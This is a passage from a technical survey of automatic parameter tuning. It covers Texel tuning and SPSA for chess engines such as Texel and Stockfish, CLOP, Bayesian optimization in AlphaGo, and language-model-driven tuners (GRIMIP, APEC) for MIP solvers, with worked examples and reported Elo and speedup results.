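where N is the number of positions and Rᵢ is the result of the game that position i comes from: 1 if White won, ½ for a draw and 0 if Black won. With K = 1, the curve is the Elo formula with centipawns in place of rating points. Österlund first chose the K that minimized E for Texel's existing weights, which was 1.13, and never changed it again. At that value, a lead of one pawn predicts a score of 66% and a lead of three pawns 88%. Doubling K and halving all the weights would leave every prediction the same, so fixing K also fixes the scale of the scores.

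According to *Depth of Satisficing* (2015), a plot of players' average results against an engine's scores follows a logistic curve almost perfectly. The logistic curve also keeps lopsided positions from dominating the fit, as Miguel Ballicora, the developer of Gaviota, pointed out in *Insanity... or Tal style?*, a forum thread from 2009. In squared centipawns, the difference between scores of 700 and 300 counts 100 times as much as the difference between 40 and 0, though White is winning easily at both 700 and 300. After logistic conversion with K = 1.13, it counts only about three times as much.

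### Three positions by hand

In three example positions, White has two bishops and Black has a bishop and a knight. The engine values bishops and knights equally but adds a bonus for having both bishops. The table shows the effect of raising this bonus from 20 to 50 centipawns, with a pawn worth 100 and K = 1.13.

| White's pawns | Result R | Score, bonus 20 | Expected result | Squared error | Score, bonus 50 | Expected result | Squared error |
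|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one more than Black | 1 | +120 | 0.686 | 0.099 | +150 | 0.726 | 0.075 |
| one fewer | ½ | −80 | 0.373 | 0.016 | −50 | 0.419 | 0.006 |
| two fewer | 0 | −180 | 0.237 | 0.056 | −150 | 0.274 | 0.075 |
| Average (E) | | | | 0.0570 | | | 0.0521 |

The higher bonus improves the first two predictions and worsens the third. E falls, so the tuner keeps the change. It would continue raising the bonus to about 66, where E reaches its minimum of 0.0514 for these positions. Three games are far too few to set a bonus, but with 64,000 games the effect of chance in individual results largely averages out.

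### From single steps to gradients

Österlund's optimizer adds 1 to the first weight and recalculates E over all the positions. If E falls, it keeps the change. Otherwise it tries subtracting 1 from the original value. It then does the same for each remaining weight, and repeats the whole pass until no single step reduces E. Österlund described some refinements in the forum thread where he first posted the method, *How Do You Automatically Tune Your Evaluation Tables*. The optimizer keeps moving a weight in the same direction while E falls, and it returns more often to weights whose changes have helped before. Squares that should have equal values by symmetry, such as the four corners for a bishop in the endgame, share one weight.

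A full tuning run usually took less than six hours on a 16-core computer. Österlund guessed that CLOP, a tuner that plays games, would need at least ten years to get reliable values for 400 weights. Match results are noisy, and CLOP has to play new games for each candidate. The error E has no such noise because every candidate is scored on the same recorded positions, so the optimizer can detect even tiny differences. Each position also provides information about every weight whose feature appears in it. The 140 positions from one game are not independent, since they share a result, but Österlund considered 64,000 separate results, or 160 per weight, more than enough for 400 weights.

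Tuners can also calculate which way to move all the weights at once. If fᵢⱼ is the value of feature j in the quiet position reached from position i, and σᵢ is the expected result there, the slope of E with respect to weight j is

∂E/∂wⱼ = −(2c/N) · Σ (Rᵢ − σᵢ) · σᵢ(1 − σᵢ) · fᵢⱼ, with c = K · ln 10 / 400.

One pass over the positions gives the slopes for all 400 weights, while estimating them by moving each weight up and down takes 800 passes. In the example, the slope at a bonus of 20 is −0.00024 per centipawn, so the tuner raises the bonus. The formula assumes that the capture search keeps ending in the same quiet position. Many tuners therefore run that search once and store the positions it reaches, which also saves time. In *Texel tuning method question*, a developer reports that repeating the capture search on four million positions took about 16 million evaluations and 20 seconds for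 each calculation of E. The developer of zurichess replied that his gradient version, about 100 lines of code, trained a new model on a graphics card in at most five minutes.

Some parts of an evaluation are not simple sums. The king safety term, for example, often grows faster than the number of attackers. In *Evaluation & Tuning in Chess Engines* (August 2020), Grant worked out the slopes for such terms in his engine Ethereal and tuned them with AdaGrad, a gradient method that adapts the step size for each weight. These derivations are easy to get wrong. Jon Dart, the developer of Arasan, found many errors by comparing the calculated slopes with the effect of small changes to each weight.

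### How much strength it added

Österlund measured each step with 32,000 fast games.

| Step | Gain (Elo) |
|---|---|
| Tuning most of the weights | 24.6 |
| Adding further weights in three stages | 4.0, 5.8 and 2.8 |
| Using positions from more recent games | 12.8 |
| Keeping positions that an earlier filter had removed | 39.4 |
| Separate queen tables for middlegame and endgame | 10.2 |
| Total | 99.6 |

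With that many games, the margin of error is roughly 2 to 4 points per step, so the smallest gains are uncertain but the total gain is not. The largest gain came from including positions where the capture search and the full search disagreed strongly. Österlund had at first removed them, expecting them only to add noise, but the engine constantly has to score such positions during a search. The last gain combines tuning with a new idea, since the engine previously had a single queen table.

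Österlund did not know whether the method was unusually good or Texel's old weights were unusually bad. Results from other engines suggest that the starting point matters a lot, as it does for solvers. Grant had already tuned Ethereal with a simpler gradient method, and his three new rounds added about 10.0, 3.4 and 2.3 Elo. Thomas Petzke had spent almost four weeks and more than 700,000 games tuning his engine iCE by match play. Petzke's *Some more tuning results* (2014) reports that refitting iCE's weights to game results took two days and gained 2 Elo, within the margin of error.

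At the other extreme, Slow Chess gained more than 300 Elo between versions 1.8 and 2.2. *Automatic Tuning & Learning for Slow Chess Blitz Classic* attributes almost 200 of these points to automatically tuned values. The estimate comes from games between versions of the same engine, which tend to exaggerate gains. The developer also used the tuner to choose new features. He gave a proposed feature a weight of zero, ran the tuner, and usually dropped the feature if E barely fell. Part of the 200 points may therefore come from new features that the tuner only helped to select.

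### Which positions to use

Fast games take little computing time. Another advantage is that they contain blunders, so they include positions in which one side is well ahead. If both players know that a feature is valuable, neither gives it up, and a fit to their games can't measure its value.

The developer of zurichess tested several ways of choosing positions in *Choosing positions for Texel's Tuning Method* (2016). The engine played 350,000 very fast games against itself, and each tuning run used two million positions from those games. The developer made three runs for each selection rule and then played matches of up to about 48,000 games between the tuned engine and a fixed version. All the rules left out positions just before checkmate.

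| Positions used | Elo change in three runs |
|---|---|
| Including captures and duplicates | +10.3, −4.2, −0.5 |
| The same, without captures or the positions just before them | −23.3, −36.1, −49.4 |
| Including captures, without duplicates | +7.6, +3.2, +1.9 |
| The same, without drawn games | 0.0, −2.4, −4.1 |
| Without duplicates or positions with four or fewer pieces besides pawns | +10.3, +7.3, +6.0 |

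Only the effect of removing captures is clear. The margins of error on the other results range from about 3 to 7 points, and the first rule alone produced changes from −4 to +10. Removing duplicates or simple endgames may help a little, but three runs are too few to be sure.

Some engines tune successfully on only quiet positions, despite the loss from removing captures. Slow Chess, for example, plays out the captures and stores the quiet position at the end, so the exchange still contributes to the fit. The zurichess filter instead threw out the whole sequence, including five positions leading up to each capture. Leaving out one-sided positions can cause a similar problem. When the zurichess developer tried this, the tuner tended to treat queens and rooks as irrelevant to winning, because the data no longer included positions in which a side was winning with an extra queen.

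An engine's own games may also be better tuning data than borrowed ones. In *Experiments in generating Texel Tuning data*, Andy Watkins reports gaining 30 Elo by tuning his engine Odonata on its own games instead of the public zurichess positions.

### Earlier fits, from master moves to game results

Deep Thought's developers tuned its evaluation in 1988 with 868 grandmaster games. They adjusted the weights so that the engine would prefer the winner's moves in each game to the other legal moves. Early versions of the tuner made the engine agree with the grandmasters more often but did not really make it play better. Later versions improved its play, and the best weights usually came after 10 to 15 rounds of fitting, although agreement kept rising for 20 to 30. Anantharaman (1997), who had worked on Deep Thought, later gained 34 rating points by fitting a software version to master moves.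 The matches had only 500 games each, which leaves a margin of error of around 25 to 30 points.

Michael Buro's *Statistical Feature Combination for the Evaluation of Game Positions* (1995) introduced logistic regression to game playing. Buro fitted an Othello evaluation to the results of about 60,000 games played by his program Logistello and another program. He compared logistic regression with two older statistical methods in 200-game matches with equal time. The logistic version scored 55.3% against one, which was not a statistically significant lead, and 61.8% against the other, which used a more complex quadratic formula and needed about 50% more time to play equally well.

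Amir Ban's *Automatic Learning of Evaluation, with Applications to Computer Chess* (2012) described a similar fit that the champion program Junior had used for the past ten years. Ballicora had such a fit working in Gaviota by 2009, using about six million quiet positions from games between computers. The first 800 or so test games suggested a gain of about 70 Elo, but few other developers showed interest. In January 2014 Álvaro Begué proposed the idea again in the thread on evaluation tables. Three weeks later Österlund replied with a complete procedure and measured gains, which made the method popular. The developers of Junior and Gaviota noticed that their engines had begun to play daring, sacrificial chess. Another developer suspected that this came from training on human games, because humans defend badly, but the style did not change when he reduced the share of those games.

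### Where the method breaks down

A lower prediction error does not guarantee stronger play. In Petzke's first attempt, E fell steadily while iCE became about 20 Elo weaker, and many smaller weights went to zero. Petzke suspected that the tuner was pushing its predictions toward draws. He then found that his logistic curve was almost three times too steep for iCE's scores. An optimizer can compensate for this by shrinking the scores, but Petzke had fixed the pawn at 100, so it probably cut the smaller terms instead. With the right curve, E also fell on a million positions that Petzke had kept out of the fit, so prediction had improved, but iCE gained only 2 Elo.

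Part of the reason is that an engine only needs to rank moves correctly. According to slides from the University at Buffalo that respond to Ban, a program can transform its scores in any way that preserves their order and still choose the same moves. Such a change can raise or lower E without affecting play.

The fit also picks up correlations that mislead the engine when it chooses moves. Texel's tuned weights deducted 128 centipawns for a white queen on b7 in the middlegame. Österlund explained that a queen usually gets there by taking a "poisoned" pawn, which the opponent is about to win back. The penalty is right on average but badly wrong when the queen is on b7 for another reason. In Slow Chess, the tuner began to favour knights on the edge of the board, probably because the engine had put them there only for a good reason, such as an attack on the king.

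Game results can also be misleading because they depend on the moves played after the position. If White is winning on move 20 but blunders on move 40 and loses, the fit treats the earlier position as lost. Buro reduced this problem in Othello by solving positions 20 moves before the end, correcting obvious mistakes with newer versions of his program, and carrying the corrected results back to earlier positions. Blunders by both sides partly cancel out over many games, but systematic weaknesses do not. If an engine can't force mate with a bishop and knight against a lone king, it will draw those endings, and the fit may lower their score even though they are usually winning. Watkins had to give Odonata enough time per move to find the mate with two bishops, which a search five moves deep could miss.

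Finally, the method can't tune most search parameters. Changing a margin that decides which moves the main search skips doesn't affect the capture search's score, so E stays the same. Developers therefore tune search parameters mainly by playing games, often with a method called SPSA. The best margins also depend on the weights. An earlier version of iCE was still 12 Elo stronger than the refitted one, and Petzke thought this might be because he had tuned the earlier version's search parameters to match its weights.

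### From fitted weights to trained networks

A weighted sum passed through a logistic curve is a neural network with a single neuron. Engines have since replaced it with larger networks, whose millions of weights are trained on game results or on scores from deeper searches. These networks can learn their own features, as *DeepChess* (2017) showed by training a network on game results without giving it any chess features. Ethereal also came to rely mainly on a network. Training these networks counts towards the broad tuning share but not the narrow one.

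## SPSA: tuning by playing games

An engine has to play games to tune the search parameters that Texel tuning can't. SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) needs far fewer games than testing each setting separately. It shifts all the parameters at once in random directions, plays the result against a version shifted the opposite way, and moves every parameter slightly towards the winner's value. James Spall worked on the method at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, where one application was timing the traffic signals of a whole road network. Spall (1998), in *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization*, estimates that adjusting all the signals together cut that job from years or decades to several months.

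### One match for all the parameters

Let f(θ) be the engine's strength with parameter values θ₁ to θ_p, and let gᵢ be the slope of f with respect to θᵢ. A tuner needs these slopes to improve the engine. The classical approach, finite differences, raises and lowers one parameter at a time and measures the effect. With 100 parameters, the tuner must run 100 matches before each step.

SPSA instead tosses a coin for each parameter, which gives a sign Δᵢ of +1 or −1, and compares the versions θ + cΔ and θ − cΔ. If the shift c is small,

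f(θ + cΔ) − f(θ − cΔ) ≈ 2c · (g₁Δ₁ + g₂Δ₂ + … + g_pΔ_p).

Dividing by 2cΔᵢ gives an estimate of one slope:

ĝᵢ ≈ gᵢ + Σ gⱼ · Δⱼ/Δᵢ, where the sum covers all the other parameters j.

Each ratio Δⱼ/Δᵢ is as likely to be +1 as −1, so the unwanted terms average out over many steps and leave gᵢ, apart from a small error proportional to c². The left-hand side of the first formula is the same for every parameter, so a single match is enough to estimate all p slopes.

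In step k the parameters move by

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + aₖ · ĝₖ, with aₖ = a / (k + 1 + A)^0.602 and cₖ = c / (k + 1)^0.101,

where k starts at 0. Spall's version has a minus sign because it minimizes a loss. According to the Chess Programming Wiki (2018), Spall recommends these two exponents because they are the lowest for which theory guarantees convergence. The shift c has to shrink because two distant settings give a slightly wrong slope, but if it shrinks too fast, the versions become so alike that the match measures only luck. In a tune of 60,000 games, with two games per step and A = 3,000, c falls to about a third of its first value and a to about a quarter. Without A, a would fall by a factor of nearly 500, so the first few games would throw the parameters about and the last ones would hardly move them.

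Spall compared SPSA with finite differences on a 412-weight neural network that controlled a simulated wastewater plant. After 80 steps the two methods had reached about the same accuracy, but finite differences had used 65,920 measurements and SPSA only 160.

### A step with two parameters

For chess, the result of a short match replaces the difference in f. Tuners for Stockfish also set r = a/c², which turns the update into

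new value = old value + r · c · Δ · (wins − losses).

Suppose an engine has a pruning margin of 150 and a bonus of 40 for having both bishops. The shift is 10 for the margin and 4 for the bonus, and r is 0.002. The coin comes up plus for the margin and minus for the bonus.

| | Margin | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Current value | 150 | 40 |
| Version A | 160 | 36 |
| Version B | 140 | 44 |
| New value if A wins one game and draws the other | 150.02 | 39.992 |

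After A wins, the tuner moves both parameters toward A's values, although one of them may have made A weaker. Such mistakes average out only over many steps, as later coin tosses sometimes pair the higher margin with a higher bonus. The steps are therefore tiny, and moving the margin by 10 takes a surplus of 500 wins.

Most of the noise comes from the games themselves. If a margin of 160 is 2 Elo stronger than one of 140, the better version leads by an average of 0.0115 wins per pair of games. At the draw rate in the first section's Stockfish match, chance moves the result of a pair by about 0.76 wins. Adding 99 more parameters that matter just as much increases this variation by only about 1%, so the number of games per step doesn't have to grow with the number of parameters.

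The random variation still does harm because it moves every parameter, whether or not it matters. At a constant step size, 60,000 games push the margin upwards by about 7, with a random error of about 2.6. If the two margins differed by 0.2 Elo instead of 2, the expected push would be 0.7 with the same random error, and the margin would have about a 40% chance of moving the wrong way. Parameters that start at their best values can only get worse. Suppose there are 100 of these, and moving any one of them by 10 loses 1 Elo. The same tune would then lose an expected total of about 2.4 Elo, even with the pull back towards the best values.

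### Kiiski's version for Stockfish

Joona Kiiski, one of Stockfish's developers, used a method of this kind before Stockfish had a public testing network. Kiiski (2011), in *Stockfish's Tuning Method*, credits it with a gain of 40 to 70 Elo. Kiiski tuned 7 to 35 variables at a time over 30,000 to 100,000 very fast games, moving each variable by 0.2% of its shift after a win. Kiiski suspected that somebody had invented such a simple algorithm long before. *Universal Parameter Optimisation in Games Based on SPSA* had proposed SPSA for game programs in 2006.

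Kiiski drew the shifts from a normal distribution, so their sizes were random as well as their signs. Spall's theory excludes that distribution because the formula divides by the shift, and a shift close to zero would produce an enormous step. Kiiski's rule multiplies by the shift, so a variable that was shifted only slightly gets only a small update. When every shift is +c or −c, multiplying and dividing give steps in the same direction.

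Kiiski's method did not converge. At first the important variables approached their best values and the engine became stronger. Then they stopped improving, while the unimportant ones kept changing at random and made the engine weaker again. Kiiski had to guess when to stop. The choice of variables also mattered a great deal. In Kiiski's experience, tuning every square of a piece-square table separately was bound to fail because changing one square has almost no effect on the results. Kiiski instead gave each 64-square table two variables, one that added the same amount to every square and one that scaled all the values by a percentage. With an addition of 3 and a scaling of 10%, a square worth 20 becomes worth 25.

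Kiiski later published a tuner that follows Spall more closely, with random signs and declining step sizes. The guidelines in *SPSA Tuner for Stockfish Chess Engine* suggest a final shift of 4 centipawns and a final r of 0.002 for evaluation parameters, and a larger shift for parameters that have little effect on strength. The tuner includes a simulator for testing these settings before playing any games.

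### How a tune runs on Fishtest

To tune Stockfish on Fishtest, a developer marks the variables in the source code and compiles it. The program prints a line for each variable with its starting value, lowest and highest allowed values, final shift and final r. The developer copies these lines into a web form, chooses the number of games and the time control, and submits the tune. According to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, a tune is useless if the values have barely changed after a few thousand games, usually because the shifts are too small to affect the results. Developers must not change the number of games during a tune, because the step sizes depend on it.

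After a tune, the developer puts the new values into an ordinary version of Stockfish, which has to pass two sequential tests against the current version before the values are adopted. The short test gives each side 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move, and the long test gives 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. The tests use new games, so luck in the tuning games can't help the new values pass. Testing can also take more games than the tune. In July 2024, Linmiao Xu took new evaluation parameters from about 80% of the way through a 120,000-game tune. The short test needed 313,696 games and the long one 228,420, which together is more than four times as many as in the full tune (Xu 2024, *Dev Builds » 20240715-1138*).

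Developers have come to prefer longer tuning games. Kiiski used very fast games because they took little computing time. In *SPSA improvements [RFC]*, the Fishtest maintainer ppigazzini wrote that very short games had not worked on the network in recent years. After Stockfish adopted a neural network, some volunteers' machines could not keep up and lost games on time. Longer games also gave a clearer signal, because almost all of them are draws and one version tends to win a pair only if its random shifts happen to point in a good direction.

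The same post lists several weaknesses in Fishtest's version of SPSA. A tune can diverge if the initial shifts and steps are too large, but users specify the final values on the form. Each iteration should use two games, but the software played two for every processor core on a volunteer's machine, so a 16-core machine played 32 games before the parameters changed. Fishtest also rounded the parameter values before passing them to the engine, which matters most when the values are small.

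### Gains and failures

SPSA's early results on Fishtest were poor. In the 2014 forum thread *Double levers*, Uri Blass complained that he had seen only failed SPSA tunes there and suspected that people were not using the method correctly. Another participant replied that the Fishtest version was still experimental, crashed volunteers' machines and gave erratic results, but worked much better locally. Kiiski had also recently used SPSA to improve the tables for the king and the knight. In *How many games do you use in order to tune one parameter*, a user called pferd mentions a tune of 12 parameters that used 200,000 games and "ended up badly".

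*Dev Builds » 20180714-0613*, an entry in a public archive of Stockfish's development versions, reports the largest tune described here (candirufish, 2018). In July 2018, candirufish tuned king and pawn evaluation values over two million games. The framework crashed frequently at that length, and candirufish thought the tune had reached its limit. Many of the smaller values kept moving throughout the tune, as one would expect from Kiiski's account. One value, for enemy pieces close to the king, had failed a test when candirufish changed it alone, but the new values passed together, gaining about 2.8 Elo in both tests.

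In February 2021, bmc4 tuned search parameters (*Dev Builds » 20210208-2042*). The short test took 117,840 games to confirm a gain of less than 1 Elo. The long test passed with 125 more wins than losses in 25,024 games, 93% of which were draws. VandeVondele's 2022 evaluation tune (*Dev Builds » 20220108-0744*) gained slightly more.

The search tune of December 2023 used fewer but longer games than the two-million-game tune. Muzhen Gaming (2023), in *Dev Builds » 20231210-2223*, used 44,000 games with two minutes per side plus 1.2 seconds per move. If both sides use their full two minutes, the games take about 122 processor days, not counting the added seconds. The new values gained 2.0 Elo in very long games on one processor thread and 3.6 on several threads. At the usual long time control they made no measurable difference (−0.6 ± 1.8 Elo). So even in chess, where every user plays the same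 game, the best defaults seem to depend on how long the engine can search.

The table converts each test's wins and losses into Elo, with the number of games in brackets. The gains are probably overestimates, because a sequential test stops as soon as the results look good enough.

| Tune | Parameters | Tuning games | Short test | Long test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2018, candirufish | king and pawn evaluation | 2 million | +2.8 (44,380) | +2.8 (32,783) |
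| February 2021, bmc4 | search | – | +0.8 (117,840) | +1.7 (25,024) |
| January 2022, VandeVondele | evaluation | – | +1.8 (61,960) | +1.6 (79,408) |
| December 2023, Muzhen Gaming | search | 44,000 | – | −0.6 (32,060) |
| July 2024, Xu | evaluation | about 96,000 | +0.8 (313,696) | +1.1 (228,420) |

Kiiski's gain of 40 to 70 Elo came from tuning an engine previously tuned mostly by hand, while these later tunes started from values that years of testing had already improved. Young engines still have more to gain, and one developer reported on Lichess that an SPSA tune added about 30 Elo.

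### CLOP

CLOP (confident local optimization) was SPSA's main competitor among engine developers in the early 2010s. It fits a quadratic surface to the win rate as a function of the parameters and plays further games where the surface is high. Coulom writes in *CLOP* that older methods of this kind often broke down when results were very noisy. A quadratic surface describes the win rate well only near its peak, so CLOP leaves out settings once it is confident that they are worse than the average of all settings tried. This gradually narrows the fit to the region around the peak.

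The surface has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 coefficients for n parameters, because it includes a term for every pair. That is 66 coefficients for 10 parameters and 5,151 for 100. In the forum thread *CLOP for Noisy Black-Box Parameter Optimization*, Coulom said that fitting them all becomes very slow, though in theory it gives the best result for a given number of games. Users can leave out the terms for pairs, but then CLOP can't represent interactions between parameters. Coulom also warned in the thread that CLOP's estimate of the win rate is too low when it covers all games and tends to be too high near the peak. Developers therefore have to test the result separately, as with SPSA.

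CLOP has worked well for engines with only a few settings to tune. Leela Chess Zero, which combines a large neural network with a tree search, played season 13 of the TCEC computer chess championship with settings from a CLOP tune of only 4,000 games.

### Bayesian optimization in AlphaGo

Bayesian optimization, like SMAC, uses a model and expected improvement to choose which parameter settings to try next. DeepMind used it to tune AlphaGo, the Go program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo explored moves with a tree search and scored positions by combining a neural network's evaluation with the results of quick simulated games, called roll-outs.

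*Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes how the AlphaGo team first tried tuning one parameter at a time, with 1,000 games for each value. Each value took 6.7 hours on 400 graphics processors, so testing five values for each of six parameters would have taken 8.3 days. The team replaced this method with a Gaussian process fitted to results from 50 games per setting. An average over 50 games has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the team gave the model this figure along with each result so that the fit would allow for luck in the scores.

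The tasks had 3 to 10 parameters each. In two design rounds before the match with Lee Sedol, tuning the search raised the win rate against the untuned version from 50% to 63.2% and 64.4%, gains of 94 and 103 Elo. The paper's abstract gives 66.5% for the version that played the match, but the results section reports that figure for a tuned formula that divides thinking time among the moves, measured against a fixed 30 seconds per move. Tuning produced much larger gains in the fast players that generated training games with about a quarter of a second per move. Four key versions gained 300, 285, 145 and 129 Elo, because settings chosen for long thinking times suited these players badly.

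With each new version, the tuner gave more weight to the network and less to the roll-outs, which eventually led the team to drop roll-outs altogether. The team had also wanted the mixture of the two to change during the game, but its starting value and rate of change were so strongly correlated that hand tuning had failed. A plot of the model showed that the good combinations all gave the network a weight of about 0.48 around move 150. The team then rewrote the formula with the weight at move 150 as a parameter, which removed the correlation.

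According to *Learning to Play* (2026), Bayesian optimization also determined the settings of AlphaGo Zero, the AlphaGo successor that learned without human games, and AlphaZero reused those settings.

### Why engine developers still use SPSA

A standard error of 7 percentage points corresponds to about 49 Elo. That is accurate enough to find improvements of 100 Elo by testing a few hundred settings, but Stockfish's developers are looking for improvements of 1 or 2 Elo. A model can pool results from many settings, but it needs far more data to detect such small effects, and still more as the number of parameters grows. Chen and colleagues say they chose Bayesian optimization for AlphaGo partly because it had a moderate number of parameters, whereas Stockfish has more than a hundred search parameters.

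SPSA also suits a volunteer network. Each machine only plays some games between two versions and sends back the wins and losses, and the server then makes a small change to each parameter. The server does not have to fit a model to millions of games. SPSA starts from the current values, which are already good. Kiiski complained that most other tuners of the time started from scratch and needed tens or hundreds of thousands of games just to reach the engine's existing strength.

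These advantages depend on the problem. SPSA needs parameters that it can shift up and down, so it can't choose among Spear's 20 options for a heuristic. For an engine with ten numerical settings, Bayesian optimization or CLOP may well need fewer games. Stockfish's developers seem to prefer SPSA because of scale and convenience more than because of a direct comparison of the methods.

### Tuning the weights of a network

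An SPSA step takes the same number of games however many parameters are being tuned, so developers have also applied SPSA to the weights of Stockfish's neural network. Ordinary training aims at better predictions, as Texel tuning does, and better predictions do not always make an engine stronger. SPSA can partly correct for this because it adjusts the weights based on the results of games.

The network ends in eight small output layers, each with 32 weights and one constant (the bias), and each used for a different range of piece counts. In June 2021, SFisGOD tuned a network over 80,000 games (*Dev Builds » 20210618-1929*, 2021). Most of the change was in positions with 5 to 12 pieces, and SFisGOD concluded that the engine had become more optimistic in endgames and less so in openings. Ten days later, SFisGOD tuned all 264 output weights and biases over 800,000 games of five seconds (*Dev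 Builds » 20210628-1931*, 2021). SFisGOD then tuned the inner layers as well, with three tunes in a row (*Dev Builds » 20210831-1056*, 2021) and then four (*Dev Builds » 20210906-1208*, 2021).

Three years later, developers used fewer but longer games. Linmiao Xu (2024), in *Dev Builds » 20240709-1635*, tuned the same 264 output numbers with two minutes per side. The successful values came after about 12,000 of a planned 120,000 games, so Kiiski's question of when to stop was evidently still open. In August, Xu (2024), in *Dev Builds » 20240820-1859*, combined the results of tuning 437 small biases and, separately, 208 weights that had been zero. A faulty script had applied both sets of changes to an older network than the one tuned. Each set still passed the short test separately, and the combination passed both tests. The last tune in the table, from November 2024, changed 489 weights and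 appears in Next Chess Move's *Update default main net to nn-1c0000000000.nnue*.

| Tune | Numbers tuned | Tuning games used | Short test (Elo) | Long test (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June 2021, SFisGOD | – | 80,000 | +1.4 | +1.1 |
| 28 June 2021, SFisGOD | 264 | 800,000 | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| August 2021, SFisGOD | 584, in three tunes | – | +1.1 | +2.6 |
| September 2021, SFisGOD | 584, in four tunes | – | +0.9 | +2.3 |
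| July 2024, Xu | 264 | 12,000 | +3.3 | +1.2 |
| August 2024, Xu | 645, in two tunes | 54,000 and 112,000 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| November 2024, Next Chess Move | 623, of which 489 changed | 31,000 | +1.0 | +1.1 |

The gains are about as large as those from tuning search parameters, but these are all accepted changes, so they don't show how many attempts failed. These tunes are also hard to classify, because the numbers are network weights, which the narrow tuning share leaves out, but the developers found them with the same tool they use for pruning margins.

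According to a February 2026 essay on chess engines, applying SPSA to network weights gains about 50 Elo. That is at least 15 times as much as any of these seven changes gained, so it can't be typical of Stockfish. A network that ordinary training had left further from its best might gain that much. In a detailed reply, the developer of the engine Viridithas objected, among other things, to the essay's description of SPSA as working without a gradient. This disagreement is mostly about wording, since SPSA estimates the gradient from wins and losses, while ordinary training calculates it from the network's formulas.

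## Language models that search settings and code

ParamILS, SMAC and SPSA tune a program using only its running times or game results, without considering what its parameters mean. A human expert reads the manual, checks the solver's log to see what took the most time, and changes a setting that should help. Language models are trained on manuals, papers and source code, so several groups have used them in place of the expert. A model can also write new code, so the search isn't limited to settings the developers provided.

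### A model inside the Bayesian loop

Asking a language model once for good settings achieves little. In *GRIMIP*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked three models to recommend Gurobi settings for 100 instances of an item placement problem. They scored each run by its primal-dual integral, the area under the curve of the optimality gap over time, which is small if the solver closes the gap quickly. Compared with Gurobi's defaults, the average score was 1.1% better with Claude Opus 4.7, 2.0% worse with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 3.6% worse with GPT-5.5.

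GRIMIP therefore lets the model learn from results, in a loop much like SMAC's.

1. Gurobi runs for 30 seconds at its defaults, and GRIMIP collects features of the instance and of the run.
2. The model picks up to six of 15 parameters to tune for this instance.
3. The model proposes five starting configurations, and Gurobi runs each for up to 300 seconds.
4. In every later round, the model proposes three candidates: one close to the best so far, one far from anything tried, and one in between.
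5. For each candidate, the model predicts a score μ and an uncertainty σ. GRIMIP runs the candidate with the highest expected improvement.
6. The search stops after four rounds without progress, or after 50 runs in total.

If y* is the best score so far and lower is better, the expected improvement is

EI = (y* − μ) · Φ(z) + σ · φ(z), with z = (y* − μ)/σ,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. With a best score of 150, a candidate predicted at 155 ± 25 has an expected improvement of 7.7 and beats one predicted at 145 ± 5, which has 5.4.

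SMAC calculates σ from the disagreement between decision trees, whereas GRIMIP has the language model write down a value. These values were not very accurate, as the true score fell within one σ of the prediction 48% of the time, when it should have been 68%. But the model ranked two candidates for the same instance correctly 70% of the time, and the search depends mainly on the ranking.

The table shows how much each method reduced the average primal-dual integral. SMAC tuned each instance separately and had as much time as GRIMIP. TuRBO is a Bayesian optimizer that concentrates on regions around good settings and doesn't use a language model.

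| Problems | Random search | Gurobi's tool | SMAC | TuRBO | GRIMIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item placement | 0.0% | 18.7% | 21.9% | 23.3% | 31.7% |
| Maritime inventory routing | 25.8% | 1.9% | 28.3% | 29.5% | 42.3% |
| MIPLIB (selected instances) | 9.9% | 3.3% | 4.2% | 12.1% | 12.7% |

GRIMIP's lead over TuRBO was large on the first two sets and negligible on MIPLIB. On two sets of easier problems, GRIMIP gained nothing over the defaults. Its main advantage is that it needs few runs, about 11 per instance on item placement. The choice of parameters mattered most. When Luo and colleagues gave GRIMIP a fixed set of six parameters, its gain on item placement fell from 31.7% to 23.3%. Giving SMAC the six parameters the model had picked raised SMAC's gain only from 21.9% to 23.2%, so the model also contributed to the search itself.

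### APEC: an agent that tests hypotheses

GRIMIP still gets only a score from each tuning run. Luo's next system, APEC, also reads the log (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond the Black Box*). It divides the work between the language model and ordinary code. After each run, a program extracts 126 fields from the log, such as the time spent in each phase and the number of branches explored, and labels how far each field can be trusted and compared. Following written instructions, the model then uses these fields to find the phase that takes the most time, hypothesize a cause, and predict how certain fields will change if the hypothesis is right. A third component enforces the time budget, stops slow runs, rejects repeated configurations and picks the winning configuration.

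On one test instance, for example, the commercial solver COPT hit the time limit of 1,800 seconds at its default settings, spending almost all of that time in the search tree at 2.47 milliseconds per node. The agent first tried a different algorithm for the relaxations. The time per node fell to 1.44 milliseconds and the run finished, but the tree still had more than a million nodes. More aggressive cuts brought the total time down to 484.5 seconds. That setting controls cuts both at the root and in the rest of the tree, so the agent tested each separately. The run took 568.0 seconds with aggressive cuts only at the root and 60.5 seconds with aggressive cuts only in the rest of the tree. The agent then undid its first change, and the solver followed the same path as before, so the new relaxation algorithm was no longer helping. Adjusting the heuristics reduced the time to 36.3 seconds. GRIMIP's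 best configuration for this instance took 61.7 seconds.

Luo and colleagues compared the tuners on the 240 benchmark instances of MIPLIB 2017. Each tuner could run for up to ten times as long on an instance as COPT's default run had taken, including the language model's response time. The speedups are ratios of shifted geometric means.

| Tuner | Parameters available | Speedup over default | Instances improved | Settings changed |
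|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 6 | 1.06 | 37% | 5.3 |
| SMAC | 6 | 1.15 | 50% | 5.1 |
| GRIMIP | a selection from 42 | 1.16 | 56% | 5.7 |
| APEC | 42 | 1.58 | 84% | 3.2 |

SMAC searched only six parameters, so it could not have found many of APEC's configurations. Searching more parameters might not have helped much, because the limit of about ten runs gave its model almost no data. Hutter and colleagues had designed SMAC for hundreds or thousands of short runs. GRIMIP is a better comparison for APEC, since it could choose from the same 42 parameters and used the same language model. GRIMIP did not have the logs, which seem to account for most of the difference. On 187 instances that COPT solves within ten minutes at its defaults, APEC achieved a speedup of 1.80, and an agent with only the raw logs and a command line achieved 1.62.

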